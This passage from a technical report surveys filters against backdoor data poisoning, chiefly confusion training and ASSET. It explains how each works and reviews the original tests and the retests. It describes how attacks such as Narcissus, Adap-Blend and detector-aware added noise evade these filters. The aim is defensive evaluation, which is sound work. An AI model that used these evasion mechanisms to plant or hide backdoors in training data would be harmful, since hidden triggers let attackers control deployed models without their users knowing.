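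No image in the confusion batch carries the white square, so the wrong labels on other cats do not contradict the rule that the square means "airplane". A stamped cat is always labeled "airplane", so the network can keep that rule, and its predictions for the 150 stamped images still agree with their planted labels.

The same reasoning applies to clean-label attacks such as SIG. The confusion batch trains the network to assign airplane pictures to other classes, while the faint stripes appear only with the label "airplane", so the network has to rely on the stripes to fit the striped images.

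### Choosing the wrong labels

It matters that step 3 excludes an image's correct label. If the labels were completely random, "airplane" would receive its 5% plus a tenth of the remaining 95%, or 14.5% in total, against 9.5% for every other class. The network would still recognise airplanes, and the defender would flag many clean images.

With more than 20 classes, each wrong label receives less than 5%, so the right label still has the largest share even when step 3 excludes it. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes of traffic signs, each wrong label gets 2.3%. Confusion training still works well there, which the calculation doesn't explain, so other parts of the method, described below, probably contribute.

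The defender draws new wrong labels for the clean images at every step so that a large network can't memorise them. If each of the 2,000 images kept the same wrong label, the network could memorise all 2,000 labels and still fit the whole suspect dataset. Its predictions would then match every label in that dataset, and the defender would flag all of it.

To exclude the right label, the defender needs to know it at least roughly. The backdoored network from the start of the procedure can predict it, since it classifies most ordinary images correctly. In the running example, that network has a clean accuracy of 93.8%, so about 124 of the 2,000 predicted labels, or pseudo-labels, are wrong. For these images, the random label matches the true one about one time in nine, which affects only about 0.7% of the labels in the confusion batches. The clean set therefore needs no labels, although it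 must be free of triggers. The suspect data must be labeled because the final test compares each label with a prediction.

### Six rounds

After one round, the model still fits some clean images. Qi and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, each time on a smaller set with a higher concentration of poison. At the end of a round, the defender sorts all suspect images by their loss under the current model and passes those with the lowest losses to the next round, which trains a new network on them and confuses it again. In the running example, with all 150 poisoned images surviving every cut, the sets look like this:

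| Round | Images in the suspect set | Share of the original | Share that is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | all | 0.3% |
| 2 | 25,000 | 1/2 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1/5 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1/25 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1/50 | 15% |
| 6 | 500 | 1/100 | 30% |

In the sixth round, the network trains on 150 stamped images and 350 clean ones, an average of 35 clean images per class. Those are too few for it to learn what an airplane looks like, especially with the confusion batches working against it, but the 150 stamped images are plenty for it to learn which label goes with the white square.

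The defender uses the sixth model to classify all 50,000 images again instead of simply deleting the last 500. The model can therefore flag more images than it trained on, which is necessary against WaNet, where 5% of the data, or 2,500 images, is poisoned.

Each round also sorts the whole dataset, so an image dropped in one round can return in the next, but an early mistake can still make the procedure fail. If most of the poisoned images have losses above the cut-off in one round, the next network trains on few images with the trigger and is unlikely to learn it. Later rounds may then concentrate some unusual group of clean images instead.

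### Identifying the target class

As a last safeguard, the defender deletes flagged images only from classes that the attack appears to target. The test resembles SCAn's but uses the confused model to split each class into images whose labels the model still fits and images whose labels it no longer fits. The defender reduces the images' features to two dimensions and describes them in two ways, first with a single Gaussian for the whole class and then with a separate Gaussian for each group. If the second description makes an image more than twice as likely, on a geometric average over the class, the defender treats the class as a target.

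In the running example, suppose the model fits only the 150 stamped images in the airplane class, and the stamped and clean images are equally spread out. If the two groups' means lie Δ standard deviations apart, the average likelihood ratio is √(1 + ε(1 − ε)Δ²), where ε is the poisoned share of the class, 2.9%. The ratio exceeds 2 only when Δ is above 10, so the test depends on confusion training to separate the groups very widely. But it compares each class with a fixed threshold rather than with the median class, so in principle it can flag several target classes at once.

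### The original tests

Qi and colleagues tested confusion training with ResNet18 on eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, averaging three runs of each. They tried to pick the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well, reasoning that attackers prefer low rates and defenders find them harder. Three of the attacks were not described earlier in this report. Trojan uses a patch optimised to excite particular neurons. CL is a clean-label attack that also disturbs each picture so that its true content is harder to recognise. Dynamic generates a different trigger for each image. The table shows the detection rates, in percent, of confusion training (CT) and two of the post-hoc filters.

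| Attack | CIFAR-10: CT | SPECTRE | SCAn | GTSRB: CT | SPECTRE | SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| Blend | 100 | 100 | 93.1 | 100 | 98.7 | 95.5 |
| Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CL | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | – | – |
| SIG | 100 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 100 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| Dynamic | 99.8 | 100 | 96.0 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 78.5 |
| ISSBA | 100 | 92.8 | 92.4 | – | – | – |
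| WaNet | 96.5 | 88.7 | 87.7 | 99.6 | 0 | 93.1 |
| TaCT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Adap-Patch | 96.0 | 77.8 | 0 | 94.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Adap-Blend | 96.2 | 90.2 | 0 | 98.3 | 0 | 0 |

Confusion training passed the 80% mark in all twenty settings, SPECTRE in fourteen and SCAn in thirteen. Confusion training's false removal rate peaked at 3.5% against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, where it deleted about 1,700 clean images to catch about 144 poisoned ones. Retraining brought every attack success rate below 4%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points.

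The filter did more damage when the training set contained no poison. It deleted 2.2% of the images in unpoisoned CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.2%. Losing 1,100 of 50,000 images at random should barely affect accuracy, so the filter probably deleted mostly from one or a few classes that the screening had wrongly flagged.

Qi and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 10% where the attack allowed it. Detection stayed close to 100% for most attacks, but it dropped slightly at a poisoning rate of 0.1% against SIG, Dynamic and the two Adap attacks. It also dropped at high poisoning rates against Adap-Patch.

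The choice of network mattered more. MobileNetV2 gave stable results, as ResNet18 did, but VGG16 and DenseNet121 often failed, even after Qi and colleagues tuned the settings for each. They think confusion training needs a network that is easy to train. VGG16 lacks the shortcut connections that help train deep networks, and DenseNet121 is very deep. The restriction applies only to the first model.

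### Larger data and malware

On ImageNet, the clean set had 5,000 images, or five per class, and the first and final models were both ResNet18. At a poisoning rate of 1%, confusion training found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images in the BadNets, Trojan and Blend attacks. It removed about 0.1% of the clean images, and the attack success rate after retraining was at most 0.1%. Qi and colleagues suggest that false removals are rarer on ImageNet because a larger dataset with a harder task is more difficult for a network to memorise.

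This result is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, 1% of ImageNet is about 13,000 images, while a class has about 1,300, so poison outnumbered clean images in the target class ten to one. Second, 0.1% of the clean data is also about 1,300 images, and the filter deletes images only from the classes it flags as targets. If it flagged only the true target class, it may have deleted much of that class's clean data, and overall accuracy would barely drop because 999 other classes remain.

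Confusion training can also work on data other than images. Ember is a malware dataset with 600,000 labelled training samples, half of them malicious, and each sample consists of 2,351 numbers that describe a Windows program. With only two classes, a wrong label is always the opposite one. Qi and colleagues planted two backdoors at a poisoning rate of 1%. The first could alter any of the numbers, and the second only those that an attacker can change in a real program file. The filter detected 99.9% of the poison for the first backdoor and 99.8% for the second, and removed 3.0% of the clean samples. The attack success rates fell from 84.0% and 62.1% to zero.

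### Attacks aimed at the method

Confusion training assumes that a network can still learn the backdoor after it has lost the ability to classify ordinary images. An attacker could try to make the backdoor depend on that ability. In an all-to-all attack, for instance, a cat stamped with the trigger square is labelled "deer" and a stamped deer is labelled "dog", so the network seemingly has to recognise the animal before it can apply the rule. At a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, confusion training still detected 86.6% of the poison and removed 2.2% of the clean data. After retraining, the attack success rate was 5.7%. SCAn had failed completely against such attacks. Qi and colleagues suspect that stamped images differ enough from clean ones for the network to fit them separately.

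They also tried an attack whose trigger is rotating the whole picture rather than adding a pattern. The filter detected 83.6%, their lowest result with the full clean set and ResNet18. After retraining, the attack success rate was 7.2%. They expect that stronger attacks of both kinds are possible and claim no guarantee.

### A theorem for linear models

Qi and colleagues prove that the method works in a much simpler setting, with a linear model and two classes. Each input is a long list of random numbers, with a constant added to one block of positions for the first class and to another block for the second. The trigger adds a constant to a third block. The defender trains on the suspect data until the model fits them, then adds the clean set with all its labels reversed and continues training.

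In the proof, the clean inputs with correct labels and those with reversed labels come from the same distribution, so their effects on the model nearly cancel. The poisoned inputs have no reversed counterpart, so their effect remains. With high probability, there is a number of training steps after which the filter detects at least a fraction 1 − *e* of the poisoned data and removes at most a fraction *e* of the clean data, where *e* is exponentially small.

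The theorem explains the mechanism, but it is of limited practical use to a defender. It assumes that the trigger occupies its own positions in the input, so it does not cover triggers made of the same features as the target class. It establishes that a good stopping point exists, but the proof picks that point using a quantity that depends on which samples are poisoned, which the defender does not know. It also requires the inputs to have more dimensions than the square of the number of clean samples. The running example would need more than two billion dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072. Qi and colleagues state that the analysis gives no security guarantee for deep networks.

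### Triggers that resemble the target class

The first retest, by Pan and colleagues, largely confirmed the original results on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 clean images, confusion training detected between 95.2% and 100% of the poison from six attacks, more consistently than the other earlier filters in the comparison. But it found none of the 25 images poisoned by the Narcissus attack, and it removed 5.5% of the clean data. The model retrained on the filtered data assigned every triggered image to the target class.

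The filter missed only one of 25 BadNets images in the same dataset, so the small number of poisoned images does not explain this failure. Pan and colleagues attribute it to the optimised trigger. If the target is "airplane", the trigger shares many features with real airplanes, and the confusion batch puts 95% of the weight on training the network not to associate those features with "airplane". The first model therefore loses the backdoor along with its ability to recognise airplanes, but the poisoned images remain in the data.

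*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports a similar weakness. In its tests, confusion training caught BadNets and Adap-Patch but failed against Grond, a newer attack, at poisoning rates below 5%, because confusion training corrupted Grond's backdoor features too.

### High poisoning rates and pre-trained networks

Pan and colleagues also counted how many poisoned images remained after filtering as the poisoning rate rose.

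| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | BadNets images missed | Blend images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| 1% | 500 | 0 | 16 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 20 | 33 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 16 | 3,659 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

These results suggest that Qi and colleagues tuned the settings for low poisoning rates. The total failure at 50% matters less in practice than it seems, since one of the ten classes would then hold more than half of the data and counting the labels would expose the attack. The 33 missed Blend images at 5% are more worrying, because in the main test at that rate the filter detected 98.1% of the Blend poison, yet the attack still succeeded 31.3% of the time after retraining.

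Confusion training can also fail in transfer learning, where the defender takes a network already trained on other data and adapts it to the suspect dataset. Pan and colleagues adapted networks pre-trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10. When they trained the whole network, confusion training detected 94.6% of the BadNets poison at a poisoning rate of 20%, but the poison it missed kept the attack success rate at 93.2%. When they trained only the last layer, confusion training flagged no images in the Blend test.

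*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) found a similar effect with 1,000 clean samples. After confusion training of only the final three layers, many clean images were still among the 40% with the lowest losses, and the defender could not tell them apart from the poison. Fixing the feature extractor limits confusion training, which can then only change how the model uses features that already describe ordinary images well. A defender with enough data could avoid the problem by training a separate first model from scratch.

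### Failures that depend on the dataset

In the latest retest, Yang and colleagues compared confusion training with SCR in thirty settings. Confusion training detected an average of 80.3% of the poison on CIFAR-10, 62.0% on CIFAR-100 and 87.0% on Tiny ImageNet, with average false removal rates between 1.2% and 2.8%. In 24 settings it detected at least 77.8% of the poison, and usually more than 95%, but in the other six it detected none in any of the ten runs. The table shows the detection rates, in percent, for the five attacks it missed entirely in at least one setting. Among these attacks, BPP reduces the number of colours in a picture, and FTrojan alters its frequency components.

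| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPP | 0 | 0 | 99.1 |
| Adap-Blend | 0 | 98.6 | 85.0 |
| FTrojan | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| WaNet | 96.8 | 0 | 99.6 |
| BAAT | 100 | 98.0 | 0 |

No attack in the table escaped detection on all three datasets, so these failures differ from the one against Narcissus. Networks can evidently learn these triggers under confusion training, at least sometimes. Two parts of the method could produce these all-or-nothing results. If the screening misses the target class, the defender keeps all the poison in it. If the network fits the poison too slowly in an early round, later networks never learn the trigger. Either way, the filter can still delete clean images, as it did in all six settings.

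### How fair the retests are

The original tests on CIFAR-10 used 2,000 clean images, and both main retests used fewer. Pan and colleagues used 1,000. Yang and colleagues used 30 per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. A smaller set represents ordinary images less well, so more clean images still fit their labels after confusion training. This may explain why the average false removal rate was higher in Pan and colleagues' tests (5.0%) than in the original ones (1.4%).

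The small clean set is a poor explanation for the zero detection rates, though. Qi and colleagues detected 92.7% of the Adap-Blend poison on CIFAR-10 with only 250 clean images, while Yang and colleagues detected none of it with 300. The original ImageNet test also succeeded with five clean images per class.

The settings are a more likely cause of the failures. Pan and colleagues kept the values from the original paper and found that the results depend heavily on how the two batches are weighted. Tuning the settings for each new dataset and attack might have prevented some of the failures, but a defender cannot tune for the highest detection rate without knowing which images are poisoned. The best substitute is to plant a known trigger in the data and adjust the settings until the filter finds it, though those settings may not work against a different trigger. A test with untuned settings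 is therefore closer to what a defender would experience.

The retests come from researchers who were proposing a rival filter or a new attack, so they had little reason to get the best out of confusion training. The original comparison has the opposite bias, because Qi and colleagues were proposing the method. They have published their code, so others can run the method as they did, but they warn that results vary somewhat between runs.

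The failure that Pan and colleagues found against Narcissus is the easiest to explain, because it follows from how the method works. It is still unclear why Yang and colleagues' tests produced zeros. A defender would have trouble noticing such a failure. In the Adap-Blend test on CIFAR-10, the filter deleted only clean images, but it deleted about 2,750 of them, a plausible number for a successful run.

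## Opposed training on clean and suspect data, without labels

Confusion training fails against Narcissus because the first model loses the link between trigger and label. Pan and colleagues, who reported that failure, proposed ASSET (active separation via offset), a filter that does not need the link. ASSET trains a network, the detector, to respond one way to clean images and another way to anything else. The clean set needs no labels, and in one version of the method, neither does the suspect data.

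### Two pushes that cancel

ASSET lowers a loss on the clean set and raises the same loss on the suspect data. If ℓ is the loss and *f* the detector, training minimises

(mean of ℓ(*f*(*x*)) over the clean set) − (mean of ℓ(*f*(*x*)) over the suspect data)

Most of the suspect data is clean and resembles the clean set. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, the term that raises the loss on suspect data and the term that lowers it on clean data therefore roughly cancel. The clean set contains nothing like a cat with a white square in the corner, so the clean-data term hardly offsets the increase in loss tied to the square. After training, poisoned images should have high losses and clean ones low losses.

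The loss is the variance of the logits, which are the scores, one per class, that a network produces before it converts them to probabilities. With *k* classes, logits *f*₁ to *f*ₖ and their mean *m*,

ℓ = (1/*k*) Σ (*fᵢ* − *m*)²

With ten classes, if all ten logits are 1, their variance is 0 and each class gets a probability of 10%. If one logit is 10 and the other nine are 0, the mean is 1, the variance is (81 + 9 × 1)/10 = 9, and the class with the largest logit gets a probability of 99.96%. Neither calculation uses a label. Lowering the loss flattens the detector's output, and raising it concentrates the output on a single class, which can be any of the ten.

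When the suspect data has labels, Pan and colleagues raise the cross-entropy instead, because it separates the two groups sooner. If the model gives ten classes equal probability, the cross-entropy is ln 10, or 2.3, whatever the label. For a cat image stamped with the trigger and labelled "airplane", raising the cross-entropy lowers the probability of "airplane", and at 0.1% the cross-entropy is 6.9. In ASSET, the poisoned images are therefore the ones whose labels the model fits worst, whereas in confusion training they are the ones whose labels it still fits. ASSET only has to detect that a pattern is foreign to the clean set, which probably explains why it can catch Narcissus.

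### Why one loop is not enough

ASSET alternates between the two goals. It takes one step to lower the loss on a small batch of clean images, then one step to raise it on a batch of suspect images. This simple version fails in two situations.

The first is a low poisoning rate. Each upward step raises the average loss over its batch, so a few poisoned images have little influence on the step. In the running example, with batches of 128 images, only about one batch in three would contain any poison.

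The second is an attack that takes many epochs to work, such as Narcissus. The detector then has to train for a long time, and a large network can memorise the data in that time. It ends up with flat outputs for the clean set and high losses for every suspect image, poisoned or not.

The failure can occur under moderate conditions. Against BadNets at a poisoning rate of 5%, the simple version flagged 39.0% of the poison and 37.3% of the clean data, hardly better than chance. At 20%, it detected 96.6% of the poison and removed 0.8% of the clean data.

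Pan and colleagues reasoned that both problems would disappear if the upward step used only poisoned images. A defender cannot supply those, but an inner loop can supply a batch in which poison is much more common. The full procedure repeats three steps:

1. Lower the variance of the logits on a batch of clean images.
2. Pick out the most suspicious images in a batch of suspect data.
3. Raise the loss on those images only.

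For the second step, the defender first trains an ordinary model on the suspect data and uses it to extract features. The defender then trains a very small network, with 128 hidden units, on these features to output 0 for a clean batch and 1 for a suspect batch. Clean images appear in both batches, so the network is trained to output both 0 and 1 for them, and ideally settles near 0.5. Poisoned images appear only in suspect batches, so their outputs approach 1. The network is too small to memorise much, but its size is sufficient because the first model has already extracted the complex patterns.

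The selection can be quite poor and still help. If a batch of 128 images contains one poisoned image and the selection picks it along with four clean ones, the poison's share of the upward step rises from 0.8% to 20%. Adding the inner loop raised detection of BadNets at 5% from 39.0% to 99.5%.

The drawback is that ASSET now depends on the traces that poisoning leaves in an ordinarily trained model. If an attacker brings the features of poisoned and clean images close together, for instance with cover samples, the inner loop has a smaller difference to detect. WaNet is the only attack Pan and colleagues tested that normally uses cover samples.

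### Results with 1,000 clean images

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 and a clean set of 1,000 unlabelled images. Sleeper Agent is a clean-label attack whose training images do not contain the trigger. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Detection rate | False removal rate | Attack success rate, unfiltered | Attack success rate, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
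| BadNets | 5 | 99.5 | 0.6 | 96.5 | 2.7 |
| Blend | 5 | 100 | 0.0 | 94.9 | 0.4 |
| WaNet | 10 | 90.7 | 8.1 | 99.4 | 1.9 |
| ISSBA | 1 | 95.6 | 0.4 | 92.6 | 1.6 |
| CL | 1 | 96.2 | 0.8 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Sleeper Agent | 1 | 96.6 | 0.4 | 76.7 | 1.1 |
| Narcissus | 0.05 | 92.0 | 0.3 | 99.7 | 9.7 |
| Average | | 95.8 | 1.5 | 94.3 | 2.7 |

Confusion training, the best earlier filter in the comparison, averaged 83.5%, and no other earlier filter found more than 12% of the Narcissus poison. ASSET found 23 of the 25 images. Pan and colleagues count the attack's remaining success rate of 9.7% as a full defence because it is below 10%, the rate of random guessing among ten classes. That standard is lenient, because ordinary mistakes by a model with 94.9% clean accuracy would produce a success rate of only about 0.6%. Either the two remaining images still plant a weak backdoor, or the optimised pattern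 looks enough like the target class that a clean model misclassifies images containing it.

ASSET filtered worst against WaNet by both measures, missing about 465 of the 5,000 poisoned images and deleting about 3,600 clean ones. But the backdoor still disappeared, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points. The missed images made up about 1.1% of the filtered data, less than the 2% or so that WaNet needs to work.

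The filter also worked across a wide range of poisoning rates. With 25 to 25,000 poisoned images, it missed at most 17 from BadNets and 13 from Blend. When four attacks each targeted a different class of the same dataset, it detected between 86.8% and 100% of each attack's poisoned images, and the rate was again lowest for WaNet.

### Self-supervised learning

In self-supervised learning, a network first learns features from a large collection of unlabelled images. Contrastive learning, a common method, trains the network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. A developer then trains only a final layer on a small labelled dataset. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the unlabelled images, and confusion training does not work on unlabelled images.

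Pan and colleagues tested three such attacks on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a contrastive method. Two stamp a visible patch on half of the images in one class, and the third, CTRL, adds an invisible frequency pattern to 1% of the dataset. ASSET detected 91.5%, 96.0% and 97.4% of the poison and removed less than 0.7% of the clean images each time. Beatrix, the best of the adapted older filters, detected an average of 25.7% of the poison, nearly all of it from CTRL.

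The patch attacks barely worked. With the first patch, the unfiltered model put 404 triggered test images in the target class, compared with 79 for a model trained without poison, and filtering reduced the number to 100. ASSET found this poison even though most filters depend on the strong response of a well-planted backdoor. CTRL was a much more effective attack, and filtering cut its success rate from 81.4% to 2.5%.

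With three other self-supervised methods, detection on CIFAR-10 stayed above 91%. On 100 ImageNet classes, with a different network, it ranged from 88.6% to 98.8%. A defender with unlabelled data may not know how many classes the final task will have, or therefore how many logits the detector should produce. This mattered little for CTRL, where detection stayed between 92.6% and 97.4% with 5 to 1,000 logits, though false removals rose to 2.8% with 1,000.

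*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) found that ASSET generally works well for self-supervised learning, but less well against stealthier attacks and at other poisoning rates. Pan and colleagues did not cover CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions. For such data, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that wrongly removing slightly more clean samples does not harm clean performance after retraining. Many of the clean samples that its detectors flag are noisy pairs that contribute nothing to training.

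### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a pre-trained network, where confusion training had trouble, makes poisoned data harder to find. Such a network starts with general-purpose features, and Pan and colleagues' plots show that poisoned and clean images overlap more in these features than in features learned from scratch. The table shows ASSET's results in their tests on CIFAR-10.

| Layers trained | Attack | Poisoning rate | Detection rate | False removal rate | Attack success rate, unfiltered | Attack success rate, filtered |
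|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | BadNets | 20 | 98.7 | 1.0 | 97.5 | 10.2 |
| all | Sleeper Agent | 5 | 95.2 | 0.5 | 98.7 | 8.4 |
| last | Blend | 20 | 99.2 | 0.1 | 93.9 | 16.2 |
| last | hidden trigger | 5 | 95.6 | 0.3 | 56.4 | 3.4 |

ASSET had an average detection rate of 97.2%, compared with 70.4% for SPECTRE, the best of the older filters. On STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, ASSET averaged 96.8%.

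The final attack success rates are higher than in training from scratch, although the filter missed few poisoned images. In a fine-tuning set of about 4,500 images, ASSET missed only about 7 of 900 Blend images, but the attack still succeeded 16.2% of the time. This may be partly because the final model classified only 74.8% of ordinary images correctly and may be easily confused by any overlaid picture.

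### A perfect detector exists, but where?

Pan and colleagues motivate ASSET with Le Cam's bound, a classic result in statistics. Let *P* be the distribution of clean data and *Q* that of poisoned data. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to the same event. The bound states that the best possible detector has an average error of

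½ (1 − TV(*P*, *Q*))

where the average is over the miss rate on poisoned data and the false removal rate on clean data. If poisoned images never occur naturally, TV is 1 and the error is zero. A perfect detector therefore exists.

In the running example, that detector checks the corner for a white square. A defender could write it only if they already knew the trigger. The bound guarantees that some rule separates the two distributions, but it doesn't show how to find that rule from 1,000 clean images and a mixture of unknown composition. It also applies to every filter, including those that detected no Narcissus images.

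Perfect separation of the available samples proves nothing, because a network that memorises the 1,000 clean images can tell them from all 50,000 suspect images without error. The simple version of ASSET fails in this way. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand when the training converges or how many samples it needs, and cannot explain why one loss works better than another.

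The premise can also fail when clean and poisoned images overlap. If 1% of ordinary photographs had a similar white square, TV would be 0.99 and the smallest average error 0.5%, but the detector would delete about 500 clean images along with the 150 poisoned ones. Cover samples create a different overlap. In Adap-Blend, cover and poisoned images carry the same kind of trigger and differ only in whether the label is correct, so a detector that ignores labels cannot tell them apart. Flagging both does little harm, because the defender doesn't need the cover samples.

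### Attacks aimed at ASSET

Pan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the whole procedure, the network designs, the suspect data and the clean set. This attacker trains a copy of the detector and adds noise to each poisoned image, adjusting the noise in 100 steps to give the image a low loss. The defender then runs ASSET from scratch on the altered data.

| Attack with added noise | Detection rate | False removal rate | Attack success rate, unfiltered | Attack success rate, filtered |
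|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 60.6 | 1.5 | 93.1 | 58.3 |
| Blend | 98.1 | 0.5 | 83.7 | 8.4 |
| WaNet | 65.3 | 5.4 | 41.2 | 11.4 |
| ISSBA | 80.6 | 0.0 | 84.1 | 22.5 |
| CL | 41.4 | 37.3 | 95.6 | 20.3 |
| Sleeper Agent | 85.4 | 0.1 | 34.2 | 2.4 |
| Narcissus | 36.0 | 17.6 | 25.3 | 5.5 |

Three attacks stayed above 20% after filtering. The noise also interfered with several triggers, most of all Narcissus's, reducing that attack's success rate from 99.7% to 25.3% before any defence was applied.

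To fix this, Pan and colleagues use the flagged images for unlearning: they train the final model to get those images' labels wrong. This brought every attack's success rate below 4%. But unlearning also damages what the model learned from clean images flagged by mistake. Against CL, clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 71.2%.

The attack was much weaker when the attacker prepared the noise with ResNet18 and the defender used VGG16. The detection rate was then at least 83.4%, and no attack succeeded more than 8.7% of the time after filtering. Pan and colleagues conclude that keeping the network design secret removes much of the risk. This protection is weak, because an attacker could prepare the noise against several common designs at once. Pan and colleagues did not test such an attack.

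### Retests

Two groups proposing their own filters have since tested ASSET on CIFAR-10 against a wide range of attacks. Yuan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in most attacks and gave the filter 100 clean images. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the other test in *RPP*. Each cell gives the detection and false removal rates, in percent.

| Attack | Pan and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
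|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5 / 0.6 | 3.2 / 47.7 | 89.9 / 17.8 |
| Blend | 100 / 0.0 | 3.7 / 12.7 | 83.1 / 16.0 |
| WaNet | 90.7 / 8.1 | 0.6 / 1.2 | 93.0 / 11.7 |
| ISSBA | 95.6 / 0.4 | 3.6 / 46.4 | 91.2 / 8.8 |
| SIG | – | 0.5 / 32.7 | 86.7 / 20.0 |
| Sleeper Agent | 96.6 / 0.4 | – | 52.9 / 15.4 |
| Narcissus | 92.0 / 0.3 | – | 92.1 / 4.3 |
| TaCT | – | 7.7 / 59.9 | – |
| Adap-Patch | – | – | 55.7 / 21.3 |
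| Adap-Blend | – | 97.2 / 39.5 | 80.3 / 10.6 |

Yuan and colleagues measured an average detection rate of 20.3% and a false removal rate of 34.6% for ASSET across their twelve attacks. In nine of the twelve, ASSET flagged a smaller share of the poison than of the clean data, so deleting images at random would have worked better. This looks more like a training failure than a small gap between poisoned and clean data.

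Yuan and colleagues suspect the cause was their choice of network, PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of the original ResNet18. But Lin and colleagues got far better results with the same network. The small clean set is also an unlikely cause, since Pan and colleagues detected 98.9% of BadNets poison with 100 clean images. A method with two nested loops can fail like this for many reasons.

Lin and colleagues' results are probably a better guide to what a careful user can expect. ASSET averaged 81.5% detection and 14.4% false removals across their ten attacks. The detection rate is respectable, but the false-removal rate is nearly ten times that in the original tests and would mean deleting about 7,000 clean images from CIFAR-10. The low detection rate for Adap-Patch is consistent with the inner loop's reliance on the first model's features.

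In tests by Lin and colleagues, ASSET detected 92.1% of Narcissus poison, almost the same as originally reported. It is no longer the only filter that can do this, as three others they tested, including their own, also detected more than 91%. Even older defences can work when the attacker uses more poison. *SAGE* (2026) tested Narcissus at a poisoning rate of 1%, twenty times the original rate, and filtering with activation clustering, SPECTRE or confusion training reduced the attack's success rate to below 13.1%, with some loss of clean accuracy.

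Classes of unequal size are a more serious problem. Lin and colleagues shrank nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and made the remaining large class the target. When the large class was twice the size of the others, ASSET's average detection rate fell to 62.2% and false removals rose to 26.0%. When it was a hundred times the size, the detection rate was 8.0%. They explain that many batches then contain little or no poison, so the inner loop cannot determine how many images to pick, and the upward step misses the few poisoned ones. Most of the other filters they tested also did badly at that ratio. The original tests of ASSET did not cover unbalanced datasets, which are common in practice.

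No published test compares ASSET directly with SCR, the strongest post-hoc filter. Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other filters but not with ASSET, and they did not test the Narcissus attack.

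## Obtaining, sizing and checking the clean set

Most of the filters described so far start from images that the defender trusts. In their tests, Qi and colleagues and Pan and colleagues took these images at no cost from the CIFAR-10 test set, which has the same origin as the training images and which no attacker had touched. In practice, a defender can collect new images, buy them, inspect part of the suspect data by hand, or let an algorithm pick out the images most likely to be clean. Images chosen from the suspect data by hand or by algorithm resemble the rest of the training set, but some of them may be poisoned. Collecting or buying images avoids that risk if the attacker has no access to them, though they may differ from the clean training images.

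### Images from another source

Qi and colleagues suggest using photographs taken in house or data from a trustworthy source. Buying data means trusting the seller, and *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) counts data bought from vendors among the untrusted sources that create the poisoning problem. A purchase helps only if the seller is independent of whoever supplied the suspect data.

New images may also look different from the old ones. Pan and colleagues measured how much this matters for ASSET by poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 with BadNets and taking the clean set from four different datasets.

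| Source of the clean set | Detection rate (%) | False removal rate (%) | Poisoned images missed, of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5 | 0.6 | 13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.6 | 0.8 | 35 |
| STL-10 | 87.3 | 3.2 | 318 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0 | 100 | 2,500 |

Pan and colleagues call the results with CIFAR-100 and STL-10 acceptable, but the STL-10 result is too weak for that description. It left 318 BadNets images in the training data, and 150 were enough for a perfect attack in the running example. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, while CIFAR-100 has different classes but comes from the same collection of tiny images as CIFAR-10. How the images were made may therefore matter more than what they show. A defender who takes new photographs should at least crop, shrink and compress them the same way as the training data.

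ASSET flagged every clean traffic-sign image and none of the poisoned ones. This failure is at least easy to notice, because the filter would delete 95% of the dataset.

### Why a random sample is not clean enough

When poison is rare, a few images drawn at random from the suspect data may all be clean, but this is not guaranteed. If a share *p* of the data is poisoned, the probability that *n* random images are all clean is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

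| Images drawn | 0.05% poisoned | 0.3% poisoned | 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 94% | 82% |
| 250 | 88% | 47% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 5% | below 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 37% | 0.2% | below 0.1% |

In the running example, where the poison rate is 0.3%, a random sample of 250 images is clean about half the time. A sample of 2,000, the default for confusion training, is almost never clean and contains six stamped images on average. Whatever its size, a random sample has on average the same share of poison as the data it came from, so a filter that looks for differences between the two has no difference to detect.

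### What a few poisoned images do

Zeng and colleagues added poisoned images to the clean sets of five defences. Only one of these defences filters training data, by checking each image's frequency components for traces of triggers. MNTD tests whether a finished model contains a backdoor. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU repair a backdoored model. MW-Net trains a model on data with wrong labels and uses the clean set to weight each sample.

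| Defence | Measure | Poisoned images in the clean set | With a pure clean set | With the contaminated set | No defence or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | detection rate | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD | area under the ROC curve | 10 of 1,000 | 99.9% | 62.8% | 50% |
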